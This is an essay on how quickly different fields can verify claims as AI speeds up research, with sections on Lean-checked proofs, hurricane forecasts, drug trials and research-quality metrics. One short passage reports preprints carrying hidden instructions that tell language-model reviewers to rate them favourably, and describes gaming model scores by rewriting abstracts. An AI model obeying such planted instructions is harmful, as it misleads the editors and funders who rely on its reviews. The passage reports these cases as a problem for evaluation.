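Fields differ enormously in how much time and effort it takes to check a claim, and in how much a check settles. Archaeologists waited almost 50 years for an independent test of the Monte Verde date, while a forecast of a hurricane's position on Friday can be checked on Friday. If a computer finds an invalid step in a proof, the proof fails as written, but a failed replication in psychology rarely settles the question as clearly. Since AI makes claims easier to produce in every field, those with quick and decisive checks should benefit most.

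### What a computer-checked proof settles

In an ordinary mathematics paper, authors skip steps that experts can fill in, and referees judge whether the gaps are harmless. In the programming language Lean, authors have to write out every step, and a small program checks each one against fixed rules of logic. If any step is invalid, the whole proof fails. Authors can mark a gap with the placeholder "sorry", so a finished proof must not contain "sorry" or any added axioms.

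Such a strict check matters because most AI attempts at hard problems fail. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other models solved none. Suppose a model submitted 68 proofs, two of them correct, to a referee who accepted both but also accepted one in twenty of the bad ones. About three bad proofs would get through, so only about two in five accepted proofs would be correct. Lean would accept only the two correct ones. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri (2026) reports a similar search that resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each, and whose many failures wasted money but did not mislead anyone.

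Lean checks that the proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that for every number *N* there is a prime *p* larger than *N* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If someone leaves out "larger than *N*", the statement becomes trivial, because *p* = 3 always works. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, but that proof wouldn't prove the conjecture.

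Checking the statement is usually far easier than checking the proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a result about the Riemann zeta function with a 199-page paper and a nine-line formal statement, which uses the standard library's definition of the function. The checker can also handle very long proofs, so nobody needs to read every line to know that a theorem is true. Levent Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which he obtained from Anthropic's models in November 2026, is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

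In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and that translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17. But Lean can't check whether a proof addresses the version of a problem people care about. By the Navier–Stokes problem, most people mean the version without an outside force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof of that version in November, according to the mathematician Terence Tao.

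Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, object that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. An AI translator succeeds when Lean accepts its output, so it may change the argument. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst case and whole texts, and a short statement is much easier to translate correctly. If the formal statement is faithful, the theorem holds even if the Lean proof differs from the written one. Their objection matters more to mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof, since they cannot assume that Lean checked the argument they are reading.

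### Proved, but hardly understood

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. Under the conjecture, no efficient method can reliably tell puzzles where some solution satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles where every solution breaks nearly all of them, unless a large class of hard problems turns out to be easy. The theorem implies many other limits. For example, one known method always splits a network into two groups with at least 87.8% of the maximum possible number of links between them, and the theorem implies that no efficient method can guarantee more.

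The proof came with a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently no human yet understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for much of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and had to ask a model to gather key claims from all over it. The paper borrowed earlier techniques without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule them out, and many of its citations were irrelevant. But she also saw a completely new construction at its centre and thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from it.

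Lean settled whether the theorem, as formally stated, was true. It could not show why the construction worked, whether it would help with other problems, or whether a more natural proof existed, as Moshkovitz suspects. Lean therefore made it much easier to check whether the theorem was true, but helped much less with understanding the result, which mathematicians need to do to build on it themselves.

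The prospect of an AI proof also started a race like the ones in structural biology. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

### More proofs than readers

The Unique Games proof was one of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems that OpenAI released that day. According to Leech and colleagues, the company claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. They count complete Lean certificates for 42%, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. On either count, most of the results lacked a full machine check, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.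 Those 17 are a small share of the 722 manuscripts, but they include only the errors found in four days.

Leech and colleagues guess that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Scientific American reports that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, and quotes a mathematician who called grading AI proofs "a painful, thankless task".

The surge in mathematics papers extends beyond OpenAI. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 47,127 entries on arXiv's mathematics list from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. To estimate how much of the rise was specific to mathematics, they built a weighted mix of 18 other arXiv subject lists that had closely tracked mathematics from 2018 to 2025. In 2026, mathematics was 11.9% above that mix. The share of authors with at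 least five submissions in those months rose from 2.45% to 3.80%. The timing fits the arrival of models that can do useful mathematics, though the method can show only that something unusual happened in mathematics.

Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, estimates that he could use AI to produce two papers a day on minor but useful problems and still read them carefully enough to catch all but subtle errors. He worries most about referees. Mathematicians review other people's papers because others review theirs, but an AI system that produces papers does not review any in return. Editors will also hesitate to ask people who mass-produce papers with AI, so they will send requests to fewer experts.

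Some people hope to avoid human referees. The website Left to Solve invites anyone to point an AI agent at one of 57,410 open problems, and accepts an answer only if it passes a proof checker. Only 1,939 of the problems already have a Lean statement, so a person or program must translate the rest, which can introduce errors like the missing "larger than *N*". Number 10's *A Public Experiment in Industrial-Scale Math Proof Production* (2026), a blog post hostile to the project, says people have already classified many of the machine-accepted proofs as answering the wrong question.

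DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, see these problems as fatal. They argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and generalising it, and that this process depends on scarce human attention. They call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" because a flood of unread proofs makes it harder to find the good ones. They are right about attention, but their argument is weaker against computer-checked truth. Checking a formal proof takes no human attention beyond reading its statement, and other proofs can use it safely even if nobody has understood it.

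AI also helps correct papers written by humans. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used it to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, including one of his own papers, and all five mistakes were real. He did not measure how many mistakes it missed.

*AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) summarises a larger study in which GPT-6.1 Sol looked for counterexamples to the main theorems of arXiv papers. The model reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September 2026. The second figure represents just two papers, but the old rate would have given about eight, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. Authors may now run such checks themselves before posting, which would mean AI has made new papers more reliable. Or the errors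 may still be there, because the model is worse at spotting them in arguments that AI wrote.

Formal checking avoids that doubt, and it has become much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. By November, Anthropic said the job took 30 hours. Quanta Magazine also reports that Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, announced in 2013 and eventually more than 500 pages long, passed a formal check in November. As recently as May, Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks was full of mistakes.

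Faster checking has not made the change easy for mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes grief and anger among them. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a declaration in which more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, said that AI companies harm the subject by using its problems as a benchmark. Other mathematicians are astonished. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that a favourite trick of his turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems.

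### Forecasts that the weather marks

AI weather models learn to predict how the atmosphere will change over a few hours by training on decades of records. They then repeat the prediction on their own output to forecast later hours and days. Google DeepMind's hurricane model also learned from nearly 5,000 past cyclones. It generates 50 possible scenarios for a storm, up to 15 days ahead.

Storm forecasters publish their predictions before anyone knows the outcome. Satellites and aircraft then record where the storm went, and anyone can measure the distance between the predicted and actual paths. A forecaster cannot hide a bad result or change the analysis afterwards, and nobody has to pay for a new experiment.

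The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. That November, Ars Technica reported preliminary figures for the Atlantic season in which DeepMind's five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by about 165 nautical miles on average, compared with about 360 for the main American physics-based model. In September 2026, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that DeepMind's model was again more accurate than the center's official track forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and about as accurate on storm strength. The news agency AFP reported in November that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

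The Atlantic has only a dozen or so named storms a season, so luck could decide a close ranking of forecasting models, but it is unlikely to explain a large lead two seasons in a row. Forecasts of extreme storms are harder to test because those storms are rare. When Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed every storm of category 3 or above from an AI model's training data, the model failed to predict category 5 storms. Scoring every forecast reveals such a weakness only once a storm of that kind occurs.

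### Drugs still have to meet patients

AI can suggest a candidate drug in days, but companies still have to test it in people. Phase I trials test safety and dose in a small group, phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase III trials compare it with a placebo or existing treatment in many more patients. The trade association BIO calculated in 2021 that this path, including the regulator's decision, takes 10.5 years on average, and that 7.9% of drugs entering phase I reach approval. If finding a candidate takes five years, doing it instantly would still leave about two-thirds of the total time.

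AI would help far more by choosing candidates that succeed. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published the best-known estimate of whether it does, based on AI-discovered drugs that had finished trials by the end of 2023:

| Trial phase | All drugs, 2011–2020 | AI-discovered drugs | 95% margin of error for AI-discovered drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 52% | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68–97% |
| II | 29% | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% |

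The phase I advantage looks real, but phase I mostly tests safety, and companies can improve their odds by choosing well-understood targets. Ten drugs are too few to show whether AI helps in phase II, where most candidates fail. If AI raised the phase I success rate to 88% and changed nothing else, about 13% of drugs would reach approval instead of 8%. If it only doubled the phase II success rate, about 16% would.

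Later results have been mixed. In 2025, Insilico Medicine published a phase II trial of rentosertib, having used AI to find both the drug's target and its molecule. The 12-week trial included 71 people with a lung-scarring disease. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity while those on placebo lost 20, but each of the four groups had only about 18 people. In the same year, Recursion dropped a drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. Takeda reported success in phase III with zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill designed with the help of computer simulation, but whether that counts as AI discovery depends on the definition.

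### Cheap data, expensive answers

Observational health research can produce findings much faster than trials can check them. The Nurses' Health Study, which followed American nurses for decades, found about 40% less heart disease among women who took hormones after the menopause. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, which had randomly assigned 16,608 women to hormones or a placebo, found about 29% more heart disease in the hormone group. Women who chose hormones in the earlier study were probably healthier to begin with, and many had started taking them at a younger age than the women in the trial. An AI agent with a public dataset can now produce an observational result in minutes, as the surge of formulaic papers on a single American health survey suggests, but it cannot shorten the trial's follow-up, which took about five years.

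Social research has the same imbalance, and its checks are less decisive, since a single replication often leaves the verdict open.

The fields line up roughly as follows:

| Field | Usual check | Time it takes | What a passed check establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer checks a formal proof | Hours to days | The formal statement is true |
| Weather forecasting | Compare the forecast with the weather | Days | How accurate that forecast was |
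| Drug development | Randomised trials | Years | The drug works in similar patients |
| Observational health and social research | A new study | Months to years, if anyone does it | The finding is more likely, but rarely certain |

Speed seems to help most near the top of the table, where a wrong claim does little damage before someone finds it.

### Machine learning does not fit

Machine-learning research doesn't seem to fit this pattern. Its experiments run on computers, so other teams can often repeat them without recruiting volunteers, which should make the field nearly as reliable as weather forecasting. But entrants in the open contest at ICML disputed claims in nearly a quarter of the papers they checked, all of which had passed peer review.

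Part of the explanation is that the largest experiments need a great deal of computing to rerun. But even a rerun that needs little computing may test the wrong thing. It shows whether a program produces the reported score again, while the paper usually claims that a method works in general. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Rerunning those tests would have produced the same high score. Finding the problem required data on new patients, which is as slow to collect as in any other medical research.

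Fields also differ in how routinely they check results. Weather agencies score every forecast, and a Lean proof must pass the proof checker before anyone calls it formal. Machine-learning conferences generally accept papers without rerunning their experiments, so a check may not happen even when it is practical. Speed therefore helps most where checks are easy to run, test the claim people care about, and happen without anyone having to volunteer.

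### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a similar divide in AI's own abilities, a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They warn that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks. When they asked frontier agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

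The divide may exist because developers can train a model on millions of attempts if a program can mark each one, but they can't have experts read millions of papers. Consistent with this, the model Jaffe and Sherburn tested became about half as efficient when they hid the scores of its experiments. But reviewers may reject a paper for being dull as well as for being wrong, so the rejections are weak evidence that the agents' findings were false. The rejected papers also came from 2026 agents, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

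Tasks that are hard to verify can also become easier to verify. Mathematics became easy to verify because people spent years building Lean and its library of definitions, and AI then greatly reduced the work of translating proofs into Lean. Kapoor and colleagues want the same effort in medicine. They accept that clinical trials slow the arrival of new drugs, but ask whether simulated testing and changes to regulation could make trials faster. The RECOVERY trial's quick start suggests that some of the delay is avoidable.

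## How can scientific quality be judged without counting papers?

Most fields have nothing like a proof checker or a weather record to show quickly who was right, but universities and funders still have to decide whom to hire and which laboratories to support. Suppose they are comparing laboratory A, which works slowly, with laboratory B, which relies heavily on AI agents, and other teams eventually check every finding from both.

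| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings published | 20 | 100 |
| Findings that hold | 16 | 40 |
| Findings that fail | 4 | 60 |
| Share that hold | 80% | 40% |

B has published more and made more true discoveries, but A is twice as reliable. A hiring committee usually sees only the first row and each laboratory's citation count.

### When a count becomes a target

A count of papers carries some information as long as nobody tries to raise it. Once a salary or grant depends on the count, a scientist can raise it by splitting one study into several papers or by checking each paper less. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018) applies the law to science and draws a parallel with New York police, who manipulated crime reports to improve crime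 statistics.

In the 1990s Australia funded university research largely by the number of papers each institution published. By 2000 a paper in a refereed journal was worth about 800 Australian dollars to the university. The Leiden Manifesto, a 2015 statement on how to evaluate research, reports that Australian researchers published more papers, but in less-cited journals.

Italy's experience suggests that citations can be manipulated too, even though they seem to depend on other people. Since the early 2010s, Italian scientists who want a professorship have had to pass two of three thresholds: number of articles, number of citations and h-index. (An h-index of 10 means that a scientist has ten papers with at least ten citations each.) Self-citations count toward these thresholds. In *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) measured the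 share of each country's citations that came from the same country, which rises when scientists cite themselves or trade citations with colleagues. Between 2008 and 2016, Italy's share rose by 8.3 percentage points, compared with an average of about 3.6 in ten other rich countries.

International collaboration can also raise that share, because a joint paper counts towards each country involved. But Baccini and colleagues cite a separate study of four Italian research areas, which found that self-citation rose significantly among scientists who still needed to pass the thresholds. That increase is harder to attribute to innocent causes.

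Citations are also for sale, and sellers who once had to write the citing papers can now generate them. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,988 papers that five suspicious accounts had uploaded to a site where scientists share their work. Language models seem to have written many of the recent ones. The team found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists, a pattern about nine times as common as in a collection of physics papers. One scientist got 224 of 436 citations from such groups. The team could collect only about a quarter of the references, so some lists may match only in part, and appearing in a list doesn't prove that a scientist paid.

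### What DORA, the Leiden Manifesto and CoARA ask for

Scientists objected to these practices before today's chatbots existed. The best-known objection is the *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA), which journal editors and publishers began drafting at a meeting of the American Society for Cell Biology in December 2012. Its more than 25,000 signatories agree not to judge an individual article by its journal's impact factor (roughly the average number of citations the journal's recent papers receive in a year).

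A journal's average citation count is a poor guide to any one paper because citations are so uneven. If nine papers in a journal receive one citation each and a tenth receives 91, the average is 10, but a typical paper has one. DORA's *Guidance on the responsible use of quantitative indicators in research assessment* (2024) also mentions that identical editorials published in several journals at once collected more citations in journals with higher impact factors.

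The Leiden Manifesto, a set of ten principles, recommends that evaluators use numbers to support expert judgement, never to replace it. It also recommends using several indicators, because a single one invites gaming, and allowing for differences between fields. Hicks and Wouters describe a group of historians who were rated poorly because they wrote books and belonged to a psychology department. For assessing an individual, the manifesto recommends reading their work.

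The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) turned similar ideas into an agreement in July 2022, and over 800 organisations now support it. The coalition's members commit to relying mainly on peer review and to no longer basing assessments only on counts of papers, citations or grants. They also agree to give credit for datasets, software, teaching and reviewing.

These rules remove the worst incentives, but following them takes more time than counting papers. A committee that reads five papers by each of 200 applicants has 1,000 papers to read. CoARA's *The Commitments* calls peer review the most robust method known for assessing quality, and also asks members to gather evidence on whether new practices, such as narrative CVs, work. None of the three documents bans numbers, so it matters which numbers evaluators use.

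### Repeating the findings

The most direct measure is the **replication rate**, the share of findings that hold when other teams test them with new data. For laboratory A it is 80%. The replication rate is the closest substitute for knowing which findings are true, but it depends on how the replications are done. SCORE's thirteen criteria of success gave very different rates for the same studies, and the size of the new studies matters as much. If all of a laboratory's findings were real correlations of 0.1, replications with 200 people each would confirm about 29% of them, and replications with 1,000 people each would confirm about 89%.

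Even an exact replication often fails to reproduce a statistically significant result. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) cites an estimate from medical research that a study that barely reaches significance has a 29% chance of reaching it again. Teams usually choose a replication's sample size based on the original effect, which is often exaggerated. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022) contains a proof that replications planned this way succeed less often, on average, than their intended power suggests. A replication rate of 80% may therefore be no cause for concern in a field that plans its replications for 90% power.

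The replication rate also does not reveal hidden null results. A laboratory that runs 1,000 studies and gets 125 significant results will have the same replication rate whether it publishes the other 875 or deletes them. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* makes the more general point that, among findings with the same p-value, the expected replication rate is the same with severe publication bias as with none.

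A laboratory can raise its replication rate by testing only safe ideas or by volunteering its strongest findings for replication. Having an outsider pick the findings at random can prevent the second problem but not the first. The large replication projects have shown that the measure works for whole fields, but it is imprecise for a single laboratory. If 16 of 20 findings replicate, the laboratory's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

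A yes-or-no verdict on replication also misses exaggeration, because an effect can replicate at a third of its original size. Dividing the replication's effect size by the original's measures the exaggeration. In SCORE, this ratio is about 0.42 for correlations but 0.18 for the share of variation explained, so comparisons between laboratories must use the same scale. Some shrinkage is inevitable when only significant results are chosen for replication. Without exaggeration, about half of replications should find a larger effect than the original. In the Open Science Collaboration's 100 psychology studies, only 17% did.

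The effect ratio and the replication rate can give different results. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, replications with newly collected data succeeded about as often as those with existing data, but the effect was weaker than the original in 87% of the new-data replications and 70% of the others. A laboratory could improve its ratio by publishing deliberately cautious estimates, which would be welcome, but it could also do so by studying only large, obvious effects, which would be undesirable.

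### Estimating replicability from published p-values

Because replications are expensive, some statisticians try to predict the replication rate from papers alone. *Z-curve 2.0* (Bartoš and Schimmack, 2022) extends an earlier version of one such method, the z-curve, which needs only a collection of significant results. An analyst converts each p-value to a z-score, which is larger for stronger evidence: a p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.96, and 0.001 becomes 3.29. High-powered studies produce many scores well above 1.96, while scores from weak studies bunch just above it. The software finds the mixture of strong and weak studies that best reproduces the pattern of scores.

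Suppose the mixture is 50 studies with 80% power and 50 with 20% power. About 40 of the high-power studies and 10 of the low-power ones would be significant. If other teams repeated those 50 exactly, about 32 of the 40 and 2 of the 10 would be significant again, so the expected replication rate is 68%. But only half of the original 100 studies would be significant. If 90% of the results in the literature are significant, many null results must be missing. The z-curve can therefore reveal missing results, which the replication rate doesn't measure.

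The estimate that 13% of positive clinical trial results are false comes from a method called z-curve. For the same trials, Schimmack and Bartoš calculated an expected replication rate of 65%, though they acknowledge that z-curve's estimates are higher than the rates found in actual replications. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) considers z-curve a viable competitor to other methods, but warns that its test for bias can miss bias when the studies differ greatly.

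The z-curve should detect a laboratory that tries different analyses until the p-value falls below 0.05, because its z-scores will cluster just above 1.96. It would probably miss an AI agent that keeps trying until the p-value is below 0.001. A contaminated sample that makes every result look very strong would even improve the laboratory's z-curve rating. The method suits journals and whole fields better than individual laboratories, which rarely have enough results for a stable estimate.

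### Points for sharing data and code

Evaluators can also reward scientists for making their work easy to check. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examines 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. A language model answered seven yes-or-no questions about each paper, such as whether it linked to its code, used public data and listed the hardware. The share of experimental papers with at least five of the seven rose from 8% to 43%. The share with both public code and public data rose from 11% to 64%.

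The team estimated from these figures, without rerunning any papers, that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. The estimate relies on a small study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024), which tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers. It succeeded, fully or partly, with 86% of those that shared code and data and 33% of those that shared only data. Applying these rates to 2024, when 64% of papers shared both and 27% shared only data, gives 0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27%, or about 64%.

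The weak point is that the two success rates come from small samples, six papers out of seven (86%) and five out of fifteen (33%). If both rates are at the low ends of their margins of error, the figure for 2024 falls to about 35%, and at the high ends it rises to about 78%. The calculation also effectively counts every paper with private data as irreproducible, although Coakley and colleagues call those cases unknown. If those papers are left out, the estimated rise is from 42% to 70%. Papers that share code may also come from more careful authors, in which case requiring everyone to share would help less than estimated.

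The direction of the trend is believable, though. The number of papers at these conferences grew tenfold while the share with code and data grew nearly sixfold. A field can therefore expand quickly and become easier to check at the same time, although that doesn't make its findings correct.

The language model checked only whether a paper mentioned a link, so authors can easily raise their sharing score by linking to an empty or broken folder. In an older study that Coakley and colleagues cite, researchers could run the code from only 48% of 601 computer science papers that had shared it. However, Gundersen and colleagues found that even poorly documented or incomplete code helped.

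Several conferences now require authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist. Coakley and colleagues found no sign that the checklists sped up improvement. They tracked one trend for each question at each conference, and only 15 of the 35 trends became steeper afterwards. Checklists may still be useful. Some practices, such as using public data, were already too common to grow much, and hardware reporting improved sharply at NeurIPS after the conference introduced its checklist.

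### Measuring disruption

A reliable finding can still be trivial, so some researchers try to measure importance. The **disruption index** is calculated from the later papers that cite a given paper or any of the works in its reference list. If *F* of them cite only the paper, *B* cite both the paper and its references, and *R* cite only its references, the index is (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*). It runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later papers tend to cite the new work without citing the earlier work it references.

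In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average disruption index fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor used this decline as evidence that science produces more papers without more progress.

Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that missing data caused much of the decline. If 30 later papers cite only a given paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 50 cite only the references, its index is (30 − 20) / 100 = 0.1. But if the database is missing the paper's reference list, *B* and *R* become zero, all 50 papers that cite it count towards *F*, and the index rises to 1. Such gaps are more common in older records, so old papers look more disruptive than they were. Park and colleagues replied that a significant decline remained even when they used their critics' data and exclusions. Missing references therefore probably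 exaggerated the decline without causing all of it.

Reference lists have grown longer, which may also distort the index. If 100 later papers in the example, rather than 50, cited only the paper's references, the index would drop from 0.1 to 0.07, although nothing about the paper had changed. Authors can inflate the index by leaving well-known predecessors out of their reference lists.

The disruption index doesn't measure whether a paper is right, since a major mistake can redirect a field. It also provides no evidence yet about chatbots. Castellacci and colleagues contrast the growing output of scientists who use AI with the lack of a similar gain in disruption, but the disruption study they cite ends in 2010.

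### Asking experts, and asking language models

Experts can judge things that formulas cannot, such as whether a question is worth asking, but they often disagree. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports that two reviewers' scores for the same grant proposal often have a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.4. Averaging scores helps because reviewers' individual quirks partly cancel out. If individual reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3, the average scores of two panels would correlate at about 0.56 with three reviewers each and about 0.8 with ten each. But few funders can find ten reviewers for each proposal, and one UK funder reports that reviewers decline nine in ten of its requests.

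Averaging reviewers' scores does not remove a bias the reviewers share. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold examined fellowship applications to the Swedish Medical Research Council and found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same scores. A famous name can also raise scores, as the experiment with the Nobel laureate's paper showed. SCORE's experts judged a narrower question, whether a finding would replicate, and were right about three-quarters of the time.

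Language models can score thousands of papers in a day. Sandström and Thelwall had several medium-sized open models score 142 of the 1994 Swedish applications. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with those of the original reviewers. The best model reached 0.33, a little over half the agreement between human reviewers. The models agreed more with one another (0.34) than with the experts, so their scores may partly reflect shared preferences.

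*Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against the judgments on a website where biomedical experts recommend papers they admire. After training on examples, the best model was more than 80% accurate at distinguishing papers that at least three experts had recommended from papers that none had. Leaving out papers with one or two recommendations made this task easier. When models sorted recommended papers into "Good", "Very Good" and "Exceptional" from their abstracts, accuracy stayed below 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. The models tested are now old, but a better model would still struggle to judge a study from its abstract, which rarely reveals a flaw in the data.

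Authors have already tried to manipulate AI reviewers. In 2025, reporters from the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found preprints with hidden instructions telling language models to review them favourably. A less obvious method is to rewrite an abstract many times and submit the version that a model scores highest.

At least one funder uses AI scores in a way that limits the harm from wrong ones. La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, has a model score its proposals and sends the lowest-scoring ones to two human experts for a quick look. It rejects a proposal at that stage only if both experts agree with the model. This has slightly reduced the number of full reviews.

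### What a confirmed finding costs

A comparison of the two laboratories is fairer if it includes the cost of research. Suppose each study yields one finding and costs 1 unit at A and 0.1 units at B, and checking a finding costs *c* units. A confirmed finding then costs (*k* + *c*) / *s*, where *k* is the cost of a study and *s* is the share of the laboratory's findings that hold. That is (1 + *c*) / 0.8 for A and (0.1 + *c*) / 0.4 for B.

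| Cost of one check | Cost per confirmed finding, A | Cost per confirmed finding, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 5.25 |

B's studies are cheaper, but B needs two and a half checks for each confirmed finding, compared with A's one and a quarter, so it costs less overall only when a check costs less than 0.8 units. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof for very little, so B would be the better investment. In psychology or medicine, a replication usually costs at least as much as a careful original study, so *c* is at least 1 and A is the better investment.

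If nobody checks the findings, whether A or B is better depends on how much harm a false finding does. Suppose each true finding is worth 1 and each false one does harm *h*. Ignoring the cost of the studies, A is worth 16 − 4*h* and B is worth 40 − 60*h*, so B is better only if *h* is below about 0.43.

Making papers easier to check would favour B, and some researchers want to redesign them for this purpose. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, linking every claim to its evidence and assumptions. The author would do this work once and save time for every later reader. The blueprint exists only as a prototype so far. An AI system could also fill in a convincing blueprint for a bad study, so the proposal needs a trial in which reviewers look for planted errors with and without a blueprint.

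### Measures for AI-driven research

**Confirmed findings per unit of cost** is the most natural measure for AI research agents because it includes the cost of the checking they leave to others. It can already be calculated in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 Erdős problems with a budget of $300 per problem, so each solution cost at most $10,200. In other fields, there seems to be no published ranking of laboratories or AI systems by this measure, and producing one would be hard without paying for replications. An agent could also improve its score by choosing findings that are easy to confirm, so evaluators would have to compare agents on the same questions.

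*Reproducibility* (2025) defines a simpler, related measure for AI research, a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the number of reproducible papers divided by the number of irreproducible ones. If each finding were a paper, A would score 4 and B about 0.67. This ratio is another way to express the share of findings that hold, so it doesn't account for cost or importance.

**Calibration** measures whether stated confidence matches results. If a system assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 findings, about 35 should hold. This matters more for B than for A. Suppose B gives 50 of its findings a 70% chance of holding and the other 50 a 10% chance, and 35 and 5 of them do hold. Other teams could then check only the first group and confirm 35 findings at a total cost of 10 + 50*c*. B would remain cheaper than A until a check cost about 5.4 units, instead of 0.8. A could sort its findings too, but it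 would benefit less because it has fewer bad ones to remove.

Calibration alone is not enough, because B could say "40%" about every finding and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody would know which ones to check. The Brier score penalises this by averaging the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the finding holds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. B would score 0.24 by saying "40%" every time and 0.15 by sorting its findings. A laboratory could still lower its score by adding claims that everyone knows to be true.

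Weather forecasters have used such scores for decades. In the sciences, the closest trials are SCORE and the Center for Open Science's public contest, which tested forecasts of whether other people's findings would replicate. A modest extension would be to ask AI agents to attach a probability to each of their own findings, and then try to replicate a random sample of them.

**Time to correction** is the time between the publication of an error and its public correction. Researchers have measured it in particular cases, though apparently not to rank laboratories. It ranged from four days or less for 17 of OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts to an average of 3.1 years for rushed protein structures. A high error rate is easier to tolerate if errors are corrected quickly, before many people have used the results.

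The average time to correction can badly mislead, because it includes only errors that someone has corrected. For example, 98.4% of the papers in which Topaz's team found invented references had no correction. If journals had corrected the other 1.6% within a week, the average would be at most a week, yet nearly all the errors would still be in print. A better measure is the share of known errors that a laboratory or journal corrects within a year. Even that favors laboratories whose work nobody examines, unless outsiders check a random sample of it for errors.
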